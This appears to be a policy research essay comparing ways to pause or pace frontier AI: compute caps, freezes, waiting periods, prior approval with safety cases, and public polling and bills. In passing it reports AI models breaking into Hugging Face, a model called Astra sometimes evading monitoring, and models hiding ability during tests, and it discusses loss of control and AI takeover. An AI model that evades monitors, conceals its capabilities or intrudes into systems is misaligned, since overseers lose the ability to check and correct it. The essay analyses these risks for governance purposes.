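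Existing laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, not to stop anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk by default if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The run in the example would use more than eight times the European threshold but slightly less than the Californian one. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a compute threshold to decide which models must undergo outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under this proposal, the government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

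A compute threshold could also trigger a pause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this because regulators can measure compute objectively and act early, whereas evaluations cannot cover every danger. Most of the safety margin described earlier allows for faulty tests and for growth in capabilities between tests. A compute limit needs little of that margin because the regulator can refuse permission before a training run starts. But the regulator still has to guess how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model.

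*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three possible thresholds as of early that year. A threshold of 10²⁶ was above the frontier, where new abilities are hard to predict. At 10²⁵, models might already have dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10²⁴ was the most cautious, but it could burden harmless models.

Any compute threshold a regulator picks becomes a weaker sign of danger over time. At the 2023 post's rate of algorithmic progress, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in two and a half years. Developers can also save compute by reusing existing models. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get much of its ability for far less compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*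 (2026). By late 2025, some models close to the frontier were well under the European threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

A model can also do better by using more compute for each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models above it. The main obstacle at the time was that many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain amount of compute. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might have wasted most of it. Getting past such plateaus takes skilled research, but better software can sometimes do it cheaply, as in Booz Allen's hacking test. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that none of the existing regimes it compared imposed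 any duty based on compute used after training.

These weaknesses matter less when a threshold only selects models for closer study, a role that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls an "initial filter". Small models with dangerous abilities will still fall below the threshold, but the large models above it are tested further, so selecting a safe one does little harm. Under a cap, a developer has no later test in which to show that a large model is harmless.

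### MIRI's proposed cap

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems.

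The ban would apply to new models somewhat smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they write, nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and a limit set too high could do enormous harm. They do not claim that models of this size are dangerous. The reader who in 2023 wanted to stop at GPT-4 made much the same argument for guessing on the safe side.

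To enforce the cap, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level if each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A small group could therefore hide a modest training run, but would struggle to hide a banned one unless it secretly gathered many more chips.

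Better algorithms would make the models from legal runs more capable every year, so the agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. This ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because algorithms are harder to control than chips. Chips come from a few factories and use a lot of power, but a new training method can fit in an email. If the ban didn't fully work, the coalition would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time it would need a new estimate of what a given amount of compute can produce.

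The plan also needs almost every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They accept that the world would give up some beneficial AI, which is the most complete version of the loss a false alarm causes.

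### Freezes and bans on superintelligence

A freeze stops progress at the present frontier, regardless of what anyone believes about the next model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues for stopping by comparing AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Slowing to 50 km/h would not remove the danger, so the driver should stop. If the comparison is fair, a freeze can be justified without locating the danger point. This reasoning does assume that the present position is safe enough. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and better software can still make existing models more capable, so a regulator that froze development would also have to decide which current systems people may keep using.

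In *What's in a Pause?*, an essay in the EA Forum's 2023 debate, David Manheim argued that governments could not yet monitor or enforce an immediate pause, and that a halt by one company or country would lack credibility and favour the least responsible developers. But if governments waited for a treaty, he thought, they would have no institutions ready once people agreed about the danger. He therefore wanted every country to pass a law at once that would, from 2025, ban the training or use of any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. Until then, governments would register large models and learn to monitor them.

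Under such a law, the ban would start on a set date, without any finding about a system. If governments failed to create the regulator, the ban would stay in force, which removes the usual incentive to delay. No such regulator existed when 2025 began, so countries that had passed these laws would have had to stop all larger models or repeal the laws. The regulator would also have needed to sort models into unacceptable, high-risk and low-risk groups, and Manheim conceded that it was unclear how a developer would demonstrate low risk.

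Later proposals target superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it. The ban would end only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban. Their bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would then require approval before such systems were deployed (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

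The permanent ban has its own danger threshold. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so a court might find that the first definition already applied to existing models. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets the second definition. A company might also build a forbidden system by accident, because it cannot know exactly what a training run will produce.

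A ban on superintelligence therefore needs a lower limit that companies will reach first. Scher and colleagues would use the compute cap to stop development before AI can automate AI research. In the Sanders and Casar bill, the lower limit is the temporary pause, which starts by law without a test for superintelligence, though officials would have to define which systems count as the most advanced.

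Even if a freeze begins without a finding that AI is dangerous, ending it requires a judgment about the danger. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 60% of researchers or 95%, and they would still need a standard for how much evidence is enough. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last decades. Ending it too early could do as much harm as failing to detect a danger under a conditional pause, though researchers would have had much longer to improve their methods.

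### Limits on pace

In 2026, many people in the industry began talking about "pacing" AI instead of pausing it. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of ability arrives. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening a curve, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

In November, Amodei proposed requiring any company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. He wanted to prevent a loop in which AI models build their successors without human understanding. He noted that companies already use AI for many mundane parts of the work, so there is no obvious point at which such a loop begins. The wait would apply whether or not anyone could identify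 that point. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

A short wait has a small effect because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. These losses add up over successive models.

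Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the proposed 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both estimates rely on the project's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. If they are roughly right, the proposal would add much less time than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier hoped pacing could provide.

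Such a wait could still be useful for testing, but the 2025 laboratory trial of novices took about eight months from its first session to publication. A regulator who wanted that kind of evidence before a model contributed to its successor would have to make the wait several times longer.

The rule also depends on the words "significantly greater". A company could divide a large improvement into small ones and argue that none of them triggered the wait. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every improvement. Inspectors would also have to watch what a company's own researchers do with its models, which is harder than checking whether the company has released one.

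Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter limit on pace in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Governments would then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and much of the rest goes to serving customers and to safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. A company could try to evade the cap by relabelling its work, since research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

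Pace limits delay a very dangerous system but still allow companies to build it. Larsen and Dean think that a year's delay would most likely not prevent AI from taking power from people, and that governments should use the year to agree on stronger rules. Häggström's objection to slowing down in fog applies most strongly to pace limits. Even if dangerous AI were six generations of models away, an assumption he calls optimistic, six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

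### Approval and safety cases

Under prior approval, a developer may not proceed until someone else agrees that its model is safe. Senator Adam Schiff introduced such a bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would set up a licensing system in which advanced models need approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Independent organisations would test the models.

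Approval that applies only to release does not cover internal models such as the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the same week, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which would combine approval with a limit on pace. But Hashim and colleagues report that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling at the rate AISI measured in February 2026, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.

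A developer seeking approval might submit a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a main claim, for instance that nobody will be able to use the model to cause a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary skill, that safeguards would stop anyone who tried, or that the model would not attempt harm on its own. OpenAI could not have used the first argument for Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking, so it would have had to rely on the other two. A reviewer would probably have questioned the safeguards, because Astra could sometimes evade monitoring.

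The reviewer still has to decide how much proof is enough. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 realistic tests and the model never misbehaves. If the tests are independent, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about one task in 1,000. A model that did a million tasks a day could still misbehave nearly 1,000 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure can do, so the reviewer again needs the estimates behind a danger threshold.

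Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover thinks companies would probably continue as before, with the reviewers' approval, and also fears favouritism between companies. Even perfect reviews of deployment would miss the theft of a company's methods, and rivals would have little reason to believe a company that only promises to stop later.

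But Westover also worries that safety cases could hold development up for too long. Whether they do depends on the reviewer. If nobody can make a compelling case, a strict reviewer would reject every advanced model, which would amount to a ban, while a lenient one would approve almost all of them. The legal requirement to prove safety would be the same under both reviewers, so the choice of reviewer and the standard of proof matter at least as much as who bears the burden of proof. Lifland thinks that disputed decisions are unavoidable but that the government should be able to block models anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

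### How the rules compare with a conditional pause

| Rule | Dangerous systems it could miss | Safe systems it would stop | How hard it is to check | Main ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Those that pass the tests or do harm before them | Few, if the tests are good | Hard: needs access and skilled testers | Weak tests, or a model that hides its ability |
| Compute cap | Efficient models under the cap | All large ones | Easier for big runs, hard for research | Distillation, and more compute after training |
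| Freeze | Secret projects, and existing models with better software | All new ones | As hard as checking the limit that defines it | Calling a new model an update |
| Waiting period | Any that a company builds after or during the wait | None, though their use in research starts later | Hard: needs a view of internal research | Splitting one improvement into several |
| Prior approval | Those with a persuasive but mistaken safety case | Many, if the standard is strict | Hard: needs judgment of a whole argument | Selective evidence, and pressure on reviewers |

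A conditional pause can fail because the danger threshold is set in the wrong place or because a test wrongly places a model above or below it. A compute cap nearly eliminates the testing error, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Only a freeze removes both problems, and only while it lasts and existing systems remain acceptable. Both problems return when someone has to decide whether to lift the freeze.

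The right length for a waiting period depends on how long researchers need to test a model and improve its protections, so setting it does not require an estimate of how dangerous the model is. A small mistake also does less harm. If the wait should have been 90 days and is only 60, researchers lose 30 days of preparation, whereas a danger threshold set slightly too high might let through a system that should never have existed. But this is partly because a waiting period guarantees so little, since a company that has waited its 60 days may go ahead whatever it has learned.

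Prior approval leaves both problems in place and counts any doubt against the developer. It is much like a conditional pause with a rule-out standard. Quick tests can no longer rule out biological danger in leading models, so the two rules would treat those models almost identically in that area. They would differ mainly for weaker models. A conditional pause lets these through after a quick test, while prior approval may still require them to wait for a full review.

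## Whether a line tied to harm gains wider support

Part of the case for a conditional pause is political, because a rule can't protect anyone unless governments adopt it. The 2023 post argued that most people accept the principle of not building a very dangerous AI system but disagree about when to treat a system as plausibly very dangerous. One strict answer is to ban everything above GPT-4. According to the post, as the condition becomes "less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm", it provokes "less and less opposition".

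That prediction combines two changes that can happen separately. A condition is less restrictive if it stops fewer systems, and more obviously tied to harm if people can see what it would prevent. The table gives a hypothetical rule for each combination.

| | Stops few systems | Stops many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously tied to harm | Pause if a model can shut down a well-defended hospital network on its own | Pause unless tests show that a model gives novices no useful help with a weapon |
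| Loosely tied to harm | Ban training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP | Ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |

If people oppose pauses mainly because of the cost, they should object much less to the rules that stop few systems than to the two that stop more. If they mainly dislike rules that seem arbitrary, they should prefer the two that mention a harm. The difference matters for safety because a danger threshold with a wide margin stops many systems, so a cautious conditional pause can be popular only if people will support a strict rule when it is tied to harm.

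### Agreement that some line exists

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023. Ninety-three percent thought AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the figure does not describe AI experts in general.

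A bigger limitation is that the word "sufficiently" is vague. Someone who would stop at GPT-4 and someone who would wait until a model could help to kill millions can both agree with the statement. The survey therefore shows that nearly all the experts agree there should be a line, but not where they would put it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most of the recent evidence on public opinion comes from the United States. Two of the polls are from organisations with a stake in the subject: the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, and the AI Policy Institute, whose *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of volunteers from online panels. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both include a question about stopping. Labow's *Most adults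 think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, which recruits its panel at random.

| Pollster | Date and sample | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025, adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds for |
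| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
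| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Labow | September 2026, 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. About two-thirds of people favour a pause when a pollster asks about it alone, or when the only other choice is no regulation. Support falls to 30% when people can choose to slow down instead, and to 21% when they can choose mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute found a similar drop in a question about local data centres. When it changed only the alternative to a proposed ban, offering data centres with safety rules, support for the ban fell from 57% to 38%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, based on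 a September 2026 poll.

These results support the claim that a less restrictive rule is more popular, but they are much weaker evidence on whether tying the rule to harm widens support. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans believed AI is developing too fast, while similar shares of both parties thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Naming a danger may therefore divide the parties less than objecting to speed. But people can endorse a priority without accepting any trade-off, and few would say they want AI out of control.

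In another comparison, 82% would forbid smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it, while 21% chose a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems. The more popular rule names a danger, which may explain some of its support, but it also takes effect later. People also had only to agree or disagree with it, and many tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. These answers don't show how much of the difference comes from the mention of control.

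An experiment could separate these effects, but no published experiment seems to vary the trigger of a pause. Researchers could describe a pause of the same length and cost to everyone, then randomly vary whether a model's size or a dangerous ability triggers it and, separately, whether it would stop few models or many. With about 2,000 people, the experiment could reliably detect a six-point effect of either change.

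Pollsters have also said little about downsides. In a partial exception, 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In 2023, a reader of Karnofsky's *We're not ready* doubted that the public would support a pause covering chips, because one long enough to matter could dismantle companies such as Nvidia, destroy many jobs and hurt the stock market. Pollsters did not mention such effects in any of the pause questions in the table.

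The 2023 post also predicted that a public campaign would end up demanding an unconditional pause because a conditional one is too nuanced. The polls suggest that people readily choose a middle option when it is explained to them. But a campaign has to fit that option into a slogan, so the prediction may still be right.

### The record in law

California provides something close to a natural experiment. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill forbade developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk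 setting.

Taken at face value, the veto supports the 2023 claim, because Newsom objected that the trigger had too little to do with harm. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, which also applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP and also defines a catastrophe by deaths and property damage. The biggest change was in the burden on developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. His signing a bill with a similar trigger suggests that the trigger was not the main obstacle in 2024.

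The comparison is imperfect because the companies had grown used to safety frameworks by 2025. GovAI reports that 11 of them adopted one after Anthropic published the first. SB 53 therefore required large developers to do much of what they already did. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that lawmakers are much readier to require existing practices than new ones, and that they care enormously about not slowing the industry. This again suggests that cost is the main source of opposition.

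The European Union's Code of Practice contains something closer to a conditional pause. A developer that signs it promises to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The developer both makes this judgment and chooses the criteria for it, which may help explain why the industry tolerated the clause.

### The calls of June and July 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a different kind of pause. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Favaro and Clark thought AI had not yet reached full self-improvement but might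 do so before most institutions were ready.

They favoured a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to "stop under the same conditions". Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a further requirement that each laboratory be able to verify that the others have stopped. These conditions concern rivals' behaviour. The essay names a danger, but the conditions don't include a test result that would show it had arrived.

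Opponents can always question the motives of whoever draws a line tied to harm, and this proposal met suspicion even though it named a grave danger. As Nolan notes, Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and some observers wondered whether the warning was also meant to stir up excitement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused the company of using safety to get rules that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies.

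Later that month, Amodei published his proposal for mandatory testing, under which the government could block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July, and its signers all worked at frontier AI companies. They warned that automated research might speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development. The website listed 1,171 signers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported a higher total in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Frontier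 Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

The signers, who are the people a pause would affect most, agreed that the world may need an option to buy time. Their support is impressive, but the text they signed contains no danger threshold and does not commit anyone to stop.

### Bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the proposals to restrain frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models: Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. The Sanders and Casar bill would go much further.

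| Measure | Does it name a line? | What crossing the line requires |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, an unreasonable risk of severe harm, for models above a set size and cost | No release |
| SB 53 (law) | It defines the harm, and each large developer sets its own thresholds | Whatever the developer's own framework says |
| Anthropic's call of June 2026 | It names a danger, self-improving AI, with no test for it | A pause, if rivals agree and everyone can verify it |
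| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | Nothing |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | A model that the government finds dangerous | The government could block it |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Yes, human-level performance across a broad range of tasks | A permanent ban, with a pause on the most advanced systems before that |

By December, three proposals included powers that had seemed far-fetched to Axios in June. Between those months, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and leading researchers signed the July statement, so nobody can say which mattered most. If the break-in did, that would be a problem for a conditional pause, because it would mean that support grows after a harm and not after a test result that predicts one.

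### Whether thresholds built consensus

In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky hoped that a broad coalition would support a promise to pause under certain conditions. He thought the promise should be acceptable to people who found the dangers far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up with the dangers, and people who cared most about America's lead over other countries. He also pointed out that people can agree on one condition for pausing without agreeing that it is the only one.

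It was reasonable to hope that a line tied to harm would gain wider support, because someone who doubts that any model will ever help a novice build a weapon can promise to pause at that point without expecting to have to do it. For the same reason, early agreement is weak evidence of what sceptics will do when a model gets close to the line. Keeping the promise would then require them to pause, which gives them a strong reason to dispute the test.

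In February 2026, Anthropic reported that using thresholds to create more consensus about risk "did not play out in practice", although it saw "some of this effect". The partial success was in procedure, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, some companies added filters against help with biological weapons, and governments began to require companies to publish their frameworks. But Anthropic did not get agreement that a particular model had become dangerous enough for everyone to act.

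That assessment deserves some caution because it helped to justify Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. It also rests largely on biology, where the company's own evidence was ambiguous, so it does not show how rivals and governments would respond to a clear result. OpenAI's finding about Astra was much clearer, but it came six months later, soon after a break-in that had already alarmed people.

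Anthropic's change of policy also revived an old argument about political strategy. Habryka wrote on LessWrong that conditional rules had attracted substantially less political interest than direct ones such as compute thresholds, which need no elaborate evaluations. He argued that since 2023 people worried about AI had put most of their talent and money into evaluations and the commitments built on them, when they could have told policymakers that progress was already too fast.

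This puzzled a defender of the conditional approach, who had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. The defender thought the weak political will of recent years was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. Habryka replied that he had never expected much support for slowing AI, and that support in 2026 was about what he had predicted in 2023, or slightly higher.

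They were partly counting different things. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is evidence that lawmakers like to use compute as a measure, as Habryka suggested, but not that they would use it to stop anyone. The bills of late 2026 lean towards the conditional side, since three of the four rely on evaluations and a power to block. But this is weak evidence, because a bill is easier to introduce than to pass.

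### Breadth against precision

*Pacing the Frontier* doesn't say when AI development should slow down or by how much, and some of its signers would probably not have signed if it had. The comments that signers added show how differently they saw the problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted companies and countries to "coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for helping to establish that coordination might be needed. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought an effort backed by the United States was essential to the liberties of the free world. The open letter of 2023 did say when to slow down and by how much, and the leading companies did not pause.

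Support can shrink quickly as a principle turns into a rule. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of people accept that companies should pause at a dangerous ability, but that a fifth of the remaining supporters drop out at each decision about which ability, which test and which cut-off to use. Only 41% would support the finished rule. A principle can therefore be very popular while no version of it has a majority.

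A vague line postpones the dispute over its meaning to a worse moment. If a law forbids "unreasonable risk" without defining it, officials and courts must decide what the words mean after a company has finished a model and billions of dollars depend on the answer. A precise line allows quicker enforcement, but companies can calculate what it would cost them and lobby against it before it passes. Vague agreements still have some value because they can create the inspectors and legal powers that a precise rule would later need.

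Moving the line closer to visible harm makes it easier to defend but reduces the safety margin. A regulator who paused development over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have faced the objection that nobody had been hurt. If the regulator had waited until the Hugging Face break-in, it could have pointed to a real victim, but the pause would have come after the harm.

A line tied to misuse might win more support than one tied to loss of control. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worry more about AI agents doing so on their own. Misuse also tends to begin with smaller incidents, so a society that waits for visible harm may still be able to prevent worse harm. It might not get that chance if a system escaped human control. An early line therefore matters most for loss of control, even though the public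 worries about it less.

### Keeping both support and caution

A legislature could vote on the harm it wants to prevent, and a technical agency could set a lower trigger for the pause to leave room for faulty tests and sudden jumps in ability. This follows the advice of Koessler and colleagues to let a limit on risk inform a limit on ability. The agency could also move the trigger as evidence changes, without a new law each time.

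A line tied to harm can still fail to win support, as the veto of SB 1047 shows. That bill combined a harm with a technical trigger, and the governor attacked the trigger. A measured ability would probably be easier to defend than a model's size, and easier still if the agency published its reasoning in advance, including how much of the margin below the danger point allows for each kind of error. The first pause would still stop a model that had harmed nobody, but the agency would have a better chance of withstanding the complaints if it had already explained the margin.

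Outside assessors could increase both support and caution. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% prefer required government review of the most capable models, while 22% prefer voluntary review. But Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to do a good job on AI, which is an argument for assessors who are independent of both the companies and the government of the day.

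Anthropic has begun testing outside review of its Risk Reports. The reviewers are supposed to be experts without major conflicts of interest who see the reports with few or no redactions and publish their criticism. This could make a company's findings more credible to its rivals, though a reviewer the company appoints is less independent than one a regulator chooses.

A clear path to resuming work should also reduce opposition, because companies fear that a temporary pause will never end. The pollsters' questions set very different conditions for ending one. A pause "until stronger regulations are in place" could last only the few months it takes to pass legislation. A pause "until their safety can be evaluated" could end once a good test exists, even if the model then fails it. A pause "until safety is proven" might last decades. A law could instead list the evidence a developer must provide,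 set a deadline for the reviewers' decision and allow work to restart in stages.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If the pause lifts automatically, a company can end it by overwhelming the reviewers with paperwork, but if it continues, the reviewers can make it permanent by doing nothing. Continuing the pause is more cautious, and a right of appeal to a second panel would make it easier for companies to accept.

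Supporters can also build the rule in steps. The goals Anthropic published in 2026 include a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as the risk grows. The early steps could consist of tests and security measures that leading companies already use, which lawmakers have been willing to require. Each step would give the regulator experience and make the next one less abrupt. The weakness is that legislatures move slowly. California took a year to get from a vetoed bill to a milder law, and at the recent pace of progress, models could reach the risk levels that several later steps are meant to address before a legislature had agreed on those steps.
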